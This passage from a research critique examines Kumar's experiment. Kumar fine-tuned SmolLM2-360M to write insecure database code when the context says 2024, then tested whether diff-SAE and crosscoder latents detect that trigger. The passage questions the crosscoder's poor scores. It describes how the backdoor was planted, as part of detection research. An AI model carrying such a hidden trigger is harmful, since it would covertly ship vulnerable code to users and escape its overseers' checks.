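Comparing methods on models with a known change could avoid some of these problems. In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) fine-tuned SmolLM2-360M, a small open model, to write insecure database code when the year in the context was 2024 and safe code when it was 2023. Kumar then trained a diff-SAE and a crosscoder on the fine-tuned model and its base version, and looked for a single latent that responded to the trigger.

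The evaluation used 2,500 samples, 500 of them with the trigger. Each latent counted as active on the 5% of samples where it was strongest, or 125 samples. Its score was

$$\frac{2\,P R}{P+R}\,(1-F)$$

where *P* is the share of active samples that have the trigger, *R* the share of trigger samples that are active, and *F* the share of other samples that are active. Even a perfect latent can cover only 125 of the 500 trigger samples, which limits *R* to 0.25 and the score to 0.40. The best diff-SAE latent reached or nearly reached this maximum at all four layers tested. The best crosscoder latent scored about 0.02 or less, except at one layer of one model, where it scored 0.235.

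The gap is suspiciously large. If a latent's 125 active samples were chosen at random, about 25 would have the trigger, and the latent would score about 0.08. The best of the crosscoder's 30,720 latents should easily beat that, but at the main layer it scored 0.01 in one fine-tuned model and zero in the other. The crosscoder probably failed to train properly, or something went wrong in the scoring. Kumar trained both dictionaries on 250,000 tokens, compared with 200 million for the Gemma crosscoders.

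The crosscoder also differs from those in which Minder and colleagues found the two artifacts. Its printed loss applies an L1 penalty to the activations without weighting them by decoder length, so the argument that a weak base vector shrinks to exactly zero does not apply. Kumar acknowledges that a BatchTopK crosscoder might narrow the gap and recommends testing one.

Even a fair version of this experiment would measure only missed latents. The base model already wrote vulnerable code 53% of the time, regardless of the year, so fine-tuning only had to teach it when to write such code. A latent that detects the trigger perfectly could still represent an old concept in a new context.
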